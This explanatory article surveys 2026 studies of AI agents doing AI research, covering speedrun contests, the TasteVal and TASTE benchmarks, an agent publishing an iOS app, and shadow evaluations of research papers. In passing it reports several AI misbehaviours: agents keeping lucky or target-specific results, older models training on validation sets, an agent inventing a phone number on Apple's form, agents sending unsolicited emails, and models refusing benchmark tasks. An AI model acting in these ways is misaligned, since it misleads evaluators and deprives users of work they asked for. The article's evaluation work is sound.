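### METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The model must reach a fixed loss (prediction error) on text it hasn't seen. From May 2024 to April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The model has only 124 million parameters, but developers have since used at least one idea from the contest, the Muon optimizer, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

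The leaderboard itself provides little evidence about agents. When METR classified the first 77 records in April 2026, four credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real but fairly shallow improvements, though many recent human records were too. The teams hadn't disclosed how much the agents cost to run, how much people had guided them or how many attempts had failed, so nobody could calculate the agents' progress per dollar.

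For the July study, METR ran agents based on six models, with up to $10,000 and five days each. The agents started from record 78, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds, and could use 32 H100s at once. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness would have greatly reduced that cost.

Because training times vary from run to run, METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, and their horizons were $0. These agents had kept lucky results, which can also happen in a self-improvement loop. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest speedup, roughly 1.3% to 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

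Some of these speedups would be useless to anyone else. METR asked the maintainer of the speedrun which changes he would accept. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training data, which the agent arrived at by timing each step of its own runs. He rejected a trick that stops updating part of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target, because it works only for that exact target. He estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from acceptable changes. Counting only those changes would lower the horizons to roughly $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

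METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but discarded those results because of contamination. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records. Starting from record 78 avoids this, since no model showed any knowledge of the records that followed. However, record 78 already contains some work by agents, which should make the horizons shorter.

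### The cost of a 1% human improvement

The estimate for humans is much less certain than the one for agents. METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken them 142 hours. Those records improved the training time by 9.8%, or 1% for every 14.5 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the contributors' estimates added up to 1.58 times the model's, so METR scaled the model's overall estimate up to 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

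The two methods agree largely because METR used one to correct the other. The time needed for each 1% gain also varied widely across the six records, from about 4 hours (5 hours for 1.3%) to 53 (16 hours for 0.3%). Opus 4.6 estimated about 7 hours for a record that took its author 40, because the finished change was small and the code didn't show the reading and failed experiments behind it.

The estimate also leaves out work that nobody could assign to a particular record. One contributor said he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations, equal to about 30% of the 1,650 hours METR estimates everyone spent on all 82 records. The estimate also excludes the work behind the research papers that inspired some records. Leaving out the contributors' GPU costs matters less, since one of them spent about $3,000 on 18 records, or less than $170 each.

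METR tested how much the assumed cost of human labour affects the horizons:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost by 60% lowers Opus 4.8's horizon by 96%. If people need only $1,000 per 1% improvement, they overtake the agent before it has found its larger improvements. If they need $10,000, they overtake it later, and the horizon is $14,400, which is more than METR spent on any run. That figure assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with another $4,400.

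METR argues that the measure is still useful for comparing models, because an error in the human cost affects all of them. That holds for the upper two estimates, which both put Opus 4.8 well ahead, but not for the lowest. The study better supports the rougher conclusion that each agent gained at most a percent or two, equivalent to one or two human contributions, in a contest to which people had devoted an estimated $250,000 of labour. It does not cover people who use agents as assistants, which may be where most of the benefit lies.

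### Prime Intellect's comparison with a human record

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports a larger experiment on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, which provides computing power and software for AI training, ran 153 agents based on 18 models, giving each agent eight H200 processors and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe needs 2,600. A new record counted only if the average loss over eight training runs beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

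Prime Intellect reports how much of the 690-step gap each model closed. For Fable 5, which got down to 2,726 steps, that is

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690, or about 82%

The results table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* also shows how far each model had got after 24 hours. A selection:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best record | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
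| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 has a large lead over Opus 5 in the final records, but it ran for three times as long. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart. Two runs of the same model with the same harness typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so their ranking could easily be chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, which favours models that had a lucky run. Both models differ from GPT-5.5 by about 200 steps, which is too much for luck to explain.

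Prime Intellect's 82% share of the human gap sounds far more impressive than METR's 1% speedups, probably in part because the models were newer. Another reason is that METR's agents had to improve on a recipe that people had been refining for almost two years, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the human record and could still rediscover improvements people had already found. Prime Intellect notes that the winning ingredients all resemble published methods. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model remembers from training, as METR's discarded runs showed. Prime Intellect also mentions Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, on which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

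Prime Intellect's figures can't be converted into expenditure horizons, because nobody has estimated what the 690 steps cost in human labour. Fable 5's run used about 1,670 GPU-hours across eight processors. Whether that was cheap depends on how long people would have taken to reach 2,726 steps.

The models mostly had the same ideas but differed in how they followed up on them. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a useful technique, because of bugs in how it had scaled the values. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with different random seeds and retested rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but might help together, and one late retest saved 31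 steps.

### Separating research taste from coding

Grok 4.5 failed partly at programming and partly at judgement, since it could have checked its code before giving up on the idea. A comparison of finished results can't separate the two. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a goal, from tactical taste, which is finding a way to reach it.

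*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the tactical kind by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which reads the task, describes an experiment in words and studies the results, but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports the results. One monitor rejects requests that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another blocks reports that contain held-out test scores or advice. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in the results should come from how the Researcher chooses and interprets experiments.

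The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to avoid contamination, but they describe one they didn't use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model predicts all nine as well as possible. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would see the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher can run another experiment to test whether that repetition helps Zulu enough to justify giving German fewer tokens, but every experiment uses up part of the budget.

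That budget is 40 hours of busy time on one H100 and 120 hours overall. Only one experiment can run at a time. The Researcher's thinking doesn't count towards the GPU budget, so a model's reasoning is limited only by the 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked under the same budgets and gave instructions to the same Coder, without AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

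### The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier

The compute multiplier is the expert's experimental compute divided by the model's, at the same score. Two runs rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker run. They charge the weaker run for its whole budget and the stronger one for the hours it needed to reach that score. In their example, the expert finishes at a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours, and the model passes 1 after 20:

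compute multiplier = 40 / 20 = 2

If the model does worse than the expert, the calculation is reversed. A model whose final score equals the expert's score after 10 hours gets 10/40, or 0.25.

The performance multiplier compares final scores and ignores how fast each side got there. It sets a deliberately naive solution to 0 and the expert's result to 1:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

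In the same example, the model ends at 1.5 on this scale, so its performance multiplier is 1.5. The formula also works when lower scores are better. If the naive solution has a loss of 5.0, the expert 4.0 and the model 3.5, the multiplier is (3.5 − 5.0) / (4.0 − 5.0), which is also 1.5.

Dividing by the expert's hours works poorly for models far from the expert's level. All models that score below the expert's first submission on a task get the same multiplier for that task, and scoring above the expert's best does not raise a model's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5, then convert the results into human units. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as the Opus 5 runs, and those were twice as efficient as the experts, its multiplier would be 3. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every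 score.

The table gives averages over the tasks for some of the models:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
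| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard setup whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. A task that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the others, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single value.

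Skipping experiments with predictable outcomes can save compute. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, along with earlier results from the same runs, and had them predict the next score. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. Researchers also need to know how large that variation is. The strongest experts measured it in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. This is odd because its predecessor handled noise carefully for Prime Intellect, where the rules warned agents about noise and the agents had eight processors for days.

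### Two doubling times from one set of runs

Jaffe and Sherburn find that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. The performance multiplier, from the same runs, doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant break in its growth.

These figures are compatible because progress on a research problem slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.25 with each doubling of GPU time, from 0.25 after 5 hours to 1 after 40. A model that is twice as efficient reaches 1 after 20 hours and 1.25 after 40, so its compute multiplier is 2 but its performance multiplier at 40 hours is only 1.25. In the same 40 hours, a model four times as efficient as the expert reaches 1.5, and a model would have to be 16 times as efficient to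 reach 2.

The same invented curve shows how steady growth in final scores can turn into faster and faster growth in the compute multiplier:

| Final score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 |

Each row has twice the score of the row above, but the compute multiplier doubles once, then twice, then four times. If the score doubled every 14.6 months, the multiplier would double every 14.6 months at first, then every 7.3 months, then every 3.7 months. It would grow faster and faster even if the models didn't improve any faster, because they would have reached the flat part of the expert's curve, where a person needs a long time to make a little more progress.

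Something like this may explain part of the break that Jaffe and Sherburn found. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, as models caught up with the experts' final scores, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14. A straight line on a logarithmic scale runs too high in the middle of the period and too low at both ends, and either a gradual bend or a sudden change would produce that pattern. However, the real curves differ between tasks, and the median doubling time stayed close to three months, between 2.5 and 3.0, when Jaffe and Sherburn measured every model directly against the experts or changed which runs count. The break appeared in at least 91% of resampled datasets in every test except the one that left out the two newest models, where it appeared in 82%.

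The lack of a clear break in final scores is only weak evidence that none occurred. The most likely date for a break is also December 2025, and a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance 12% of the time if there were no break. Testing more tasks might show that the break is real.

The three-month trend matters to a laboratory that is short of computing power, because it describes the gain from reaching a known result in half the time. It doesn't mean that models produce results twice as good every three months. Opus 5.5's final scores are only 14% further from the naive solution than the experts' are.

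### How well the expert comparison holds up

Progress on the eight tasks is unusually easy to measure. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and is nearly free of noise, and the Researcher can see its score on a validation set that closely matches the final test. In a laboratory, people often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to imitate this on four tasks by hiding the scoring rule and the validation set. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores and would presumably have done worse without them, so 0.54 probably understates how well Opus 5 compares with people working under the same conditions.

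With 24 experts on eight tasks, each human baseline is the best of about three attempts. The best of three equally skilled people will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above their mean, so Opus 5.5 had to beat a better-than-typical attempt. But a few more experts could easily have produced a better attempt on some tasks. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 accounts for the choice of tasks and for variation between the model's runs. It treats the experts' results as fixed, so it understates the uncertainty about whether Opus 5.5 beats good researchers.

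The split between Researcher and Coder probably put people at only a small disadvantage. The monitor rejected about 5.6 of an expert's experiments per run and only 0.5 of Opus 5.5's, mostly because the experts' descriptions left too much out. But rejections used no GPU time, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. The split doesn't seem to matter much for models either. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 as a Researcher, and the work cost about half as much.

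Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusals as missing data. With all scores based on the other seven tasks, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 and Fable 5.1 had 1.68, almost the same as before. This is a fair way to measure skill, but a laboratory that needed the eighth task done could not have relied on either model. Fable 5 refused so many tasks that it isn't in the results.

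Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't check whether they resemble real research or whether the scoring has faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for reward hacking by having an AI auditor read every run and manually checking whatever it flagged. They found none in the official submissions of the four leading models. Among older models, a common violation was training on the validation set.

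Cost affects the comparison more than any of these problems. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the Coder and the GPU, while an average expert run cost $9,123. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, $282 pays for less than two and a half hours of work. The multiplier doesn't account for this difference, and some of the savings could buy better results. For example, Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at a low reasoning setting to 1.29 at the maximum. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted cost, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout, so it has no well-defined expenditure horizon within the budgets they tried. The pattern seen in RE-Bench, where agents start fast and then fall behind, no longer held on these tasks.

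The improvements were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions that Researchers chose as final. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions were similar, with 92% following known recipes or combining known parts. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for invention, in which case the benchmark can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

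### Agreement with researchers instead of results

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test how well the Researcher chooses what to work on. That choice is harder to score because running every candidate project to see which succeeds would cost too much. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses researchers' opinions instead. A model compares two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its pick counts as correct if it agrees with experienced researchers.

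Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and most of the effort went into getting researchers to agree on how good they were. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the two pairs, which had held separate discussions. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, close to chance, and 68% afterwards among preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on 77% of them.

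The best model, Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs. The standard error is about 5 points, so this is only just distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models were within two standard errors of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do well on tests of practical work. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each answers it.

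A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while the models could not. The reply conceded the point but argued that giving models more time to reason is the better comparison. However, besides adding thinking time, discussion draws people towards a shared view, so a model with sensible but different priorities would lose points for them.

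TasteVal and TASTE differ mainly in how they score unpopular judgements. In TasteVal, a Researcher's score goes up if its experiment works, even if every expert would have dismissed the proposal. TASTE counts the same judgement as an error, and nobody finds out whether the rejected proposal would have succeeded. Baig and colleagues chose to score against expert opinions because many questions in AI safety have no result that anyone could check soon. TASTE can show that a model doesn't yet share researchers' preferences, which is weaker than showing that its judgement is worse.

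*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure also rewards conformity, since a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 gets no credit.

Choosing a question and designing a study seem to be separate skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same is true of AI research, TasteVal's three-month doubling time describes the part of research taste that is improving faster.

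## Research questions and real projects without an answer key

TasteVal could compare models with experts because a program could score every result. Much research can't be scored this way. A good paper needs a question worth answering, relevant experiments and conclusions that the results support, and no scoring script can check all of these. Practical projects also include steps that no test suite covers, such as getting an app through a company's approval process. Evaluators can still ask experts to judge an agent's work. They can also give the agent a problem that people have already solved, keep the solution hidden and compare it with the agent's.

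Both methods are much less convenient than benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that anyone can rerun, while the main studies of open-ended work cover one app, two research papers and one training method. Experts can take days to review a single result, and nobody can afford enough runs to learn how much of it was due to luck.

### Five dimensions of an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues, who coined the term open-world evaluation, classify evaluations along five dimensions:

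| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks, with many steps that depend on each other |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when the obstacle has nothing to do with the skill under test |
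| Method of evaluation | One average over many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five conditions. The C compiler experiment ran in a sealed environment, but it counts because it was a single long project that people studied in detail. Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser took place in the real world, but its main aim was to fix the browser rather than to learn what agents can do. Whether a set of tasks counts can also depend on how it is graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for grading by experts, but people often cite results from a version graded by a language model.

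Kapoor and colleagues describe ten earlier evaluations of this kind. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars and had no clear relation to how hard the task was. The only account of an experiment often came from the people who ran it.

### An iOS app for about $1,000

To run such evaluations regularly, Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first test, an agent had to publish a simple app in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were less interested in the programming than in the steps after it. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's compliance forms and respond to the company's reviewers.

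The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Apple requires a person to set up the developer account and start the public release, so the team did those two things. The agent succeeded if the app appeared in the store. The team also counted each time a person had to step in and recorded whether the agent was at fault.

Two dry runs, which stopped before submission, exposed faults in the setup. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

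People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash of OpenClaw. For example, Apple blocks software from clicking through its two-factor authentication, so a person had to do it. The fifth was avoidable. The agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier and asked for help, then found a stored key and continued without signing in. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to poor memory management over a long task, since the agent knew how to use the key once it found it.

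Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest of the $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had replied. The agent noticed the expense and, unprompted, handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

This run would pass if it were scored like a benchmark task, but the logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The team had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to make one up. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication is weak evidence of quality.

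The experiment is good evidence that an agent can get a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. It doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. It also doesn't show how an agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections. One success may be enough for early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it, since anyone with a similar setup could start submitting apps in bulk.

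### What the authors concede and recommend

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to separate an agent's achievement from the help it received. They counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault but say this was a judgement call. They recommend that evaluators allow help with incidental obstacles but record when, why and how people stepped in.

The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even an automated search may miss something important. Publishing them lets others check the analysis and look for what the first team missed, although it doesn't make the run easier to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues also want a second agent to watch for problems as they happen, because nobody noticed the false phone number until later. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

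The internet changes too. An agent that publishes an app next year may find a description of this experiment online, so a better result wouldn't necessarily mean the agent is more capable. Benchmarks that allow web access have the same problem.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend that evaluators state in advance what capability the test measures, hold dry runs and report costs. Where money allows, they would also like evaluators to report the success rate for a given budget alongside the best case. The C compiler experiment shows why it matters to state the capability. Some people were impressed that agents had done months of expert work in days, while critics compared the program with what a good compiler engineer would write. Both groups could be right, because the experiment was stronger evidence about how long agents can work productively than about the quality of the finished software.

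### Why not ordinary peer review?

Scientific papers already go through expert review, so a developer could submit an agent's paper to a conference, and some have. In 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sent three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such results are weak evidence.

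Whether a conference accepts a paper depends partly on chance. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers are also short of time and may not know the subject well. Since an agent can write papers cheaply, a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each of 20 papers had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

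Sakana disclosed how many papers it had submitted, but readers can't rely on such disclosure. Kirgis and colleagues instead looked for reviewers who knew the question thoroughly and would see every attempt.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

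In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported shadow evaluations of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, with two authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, with an author from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model trained to make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data the model learned from. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

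Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 in AI model credits, further credits for renting GPUs, open web access and a five-day deadline. The agents could send drafts to a helper agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The team stepped in to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline to six days and ask for a more readable final version.

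The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Model credits used | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU credits used | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |

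Most of the engineering went well. The agents read widely, rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers found some value in the results. For instance, the personas agent trained models on text in the style of harmful responses and found that this alone did not make them misbehave more widely.

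R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the agents as good at the parts of research that people can specify in advance and bad at the parts that need judgement. That is roughly right, but the agents' first hypotheses are an exception. Nobody had specified them, and both reviewers thought them similar to their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

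### Bad directions that the agents didn't abandon

The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. After five hours, it had encouraging results from one of them, so it ignored the other two. The instructions called for 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a helper agent judged that less was enough. The helper approved the work the first time it was asked.

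The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage in detecting changed data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't support such a general claim. The agent had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never tried a new approach.

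The agent's own reviewer recommended rejecting all ten drafts it read. The agent responded to serious criticism mainly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

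The AI reviews had already identified many of the faults the human reviewers found, but buried them among minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their data can't establish whether AI models can recognise good research before they can produce it. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record, so a fair test would include some good papers.

The task may have encouraged the negative results, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed. Still, they could have gone back to exploring while they had time and money, and they had helper agents that could have started afresh with no record of the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues call the missing skill creative problem solving. Some of their co-authors instead blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to stick to an early belief. The logs of what the agents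 did are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### The check with GPT-5.6 Sol

A fault in OpenClaw crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's fix restarted the agent with a short summary, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The agent lost some of its memory of the work at each restart. This could help explain why the agents forgot instructions such as the nine-page limit, which both papers exceeded. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the run with fewer of them had similar failures.

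Comparing two runs on different questions can't rule out the fault. A better check was to repeat the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Whenever Sol stopped early, a loop ran another copy of the model to review the paper, then prompted Sol to continue.

Sol also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution, and its paper had badly formatted figures. Unlike Opus, it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had nearly 100 hours left when the money ran out. It had already spent most of the money when it began testing its chosen solution on a larger scale. It improved on Opus in one respect, by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, while Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes.

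The run makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus alone was to blame. But the comparison rests on the failures the team identified in Sol's work, not on another score out of 6. Both models planned badly, but the run shows that unused money wasn't a problem they shared. A larger budget might have helped Sol but probably not Opus.

### Two papers and reviewers who knew

Two papers can't provide a useful estimate of how often agents succeed. Before the runs, the survey's median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that were true, both papers would fail with a probability of 0.7², or 49%. If p is the true chance of success for each paper, two failures have a probability below 5% only when

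(1 − p)² < 0.05

which requires p to be above about 78%. Counting only acceptances and rejections, the study therefore rules out little more than a very high success rate.

The reviewers gave scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, so the papers weren't close to acceptance. Similar mistakes appeared in the pilot runs and the check with Sol, so the evidence that agents make these mistakes is fairly good. How common the mistakes are on other kinds of research question is unknown, and Kirgis and colleagues note that routine questions may need less creativity.

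The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have undervalued a different approach. Africa and Nguyen also co-authored the evaluation. The paper discloses as a possible bias that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

Bias could have affected the scores for significance or originality, but it can't explain a paper over the page limit or a main text with no figures, when the original authors' paper had 15. The AI reviewers, which had no rival paper, found many of the same weaknesses. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and nobody knows what score a good researcher would have received after six days on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the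 Opus agents left resources unused and that the main complaints concerned poor choices rather than too few experiments. That makes it unlikely that more time would have fixed these papers, but it doesn't show that people would have done better in six days.

A larger study could include short human projects among the agents' papers and have outside experts grade them all without knowing who wrote which. This would take a lot of work. The team spent over a hundred hours just on the logs of these runs, according to AI as Normal Technology's essay about the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

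### InnovationEval and the hidden human method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares a model's work with a human discovery instead of relying on a reviewer's overall verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported its early results in October. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper in training, each had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access.

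Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, against 40 in TasteVal, but neither found anything comparable to SDPO.

The results are easiest to follow as a share of the human gain. This share, like TasteVal's performance multiplier, sets the starting point at 0 and the human result at 1. The starting point here is the existing method.

Suppose the existing method scored 60 and SDPO scored 70. An agent that reached 63.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain, and one that reached 61.5 would have achieved 15%. These scores are invented, but 35% and 15% are the two figures Epoch reports for the same piece of work by Sol.

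The 35% figure is generous because it doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Epoch got the 15% figure by comparing the methods after similar running times and counting only the part of Sol's work that fell within the task. The lower figure is the better measure of Sol's contribution, because a researcher could have used the extra time to train with SDPO. The higher figure would matter more to someone who cares only about the final score and can wait longer for it.

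Sol seems to have reached the 15% by copying earlier methods that it had access to, so this small improvement isn't evidence of invention.

### Reruns and overstated write-ups

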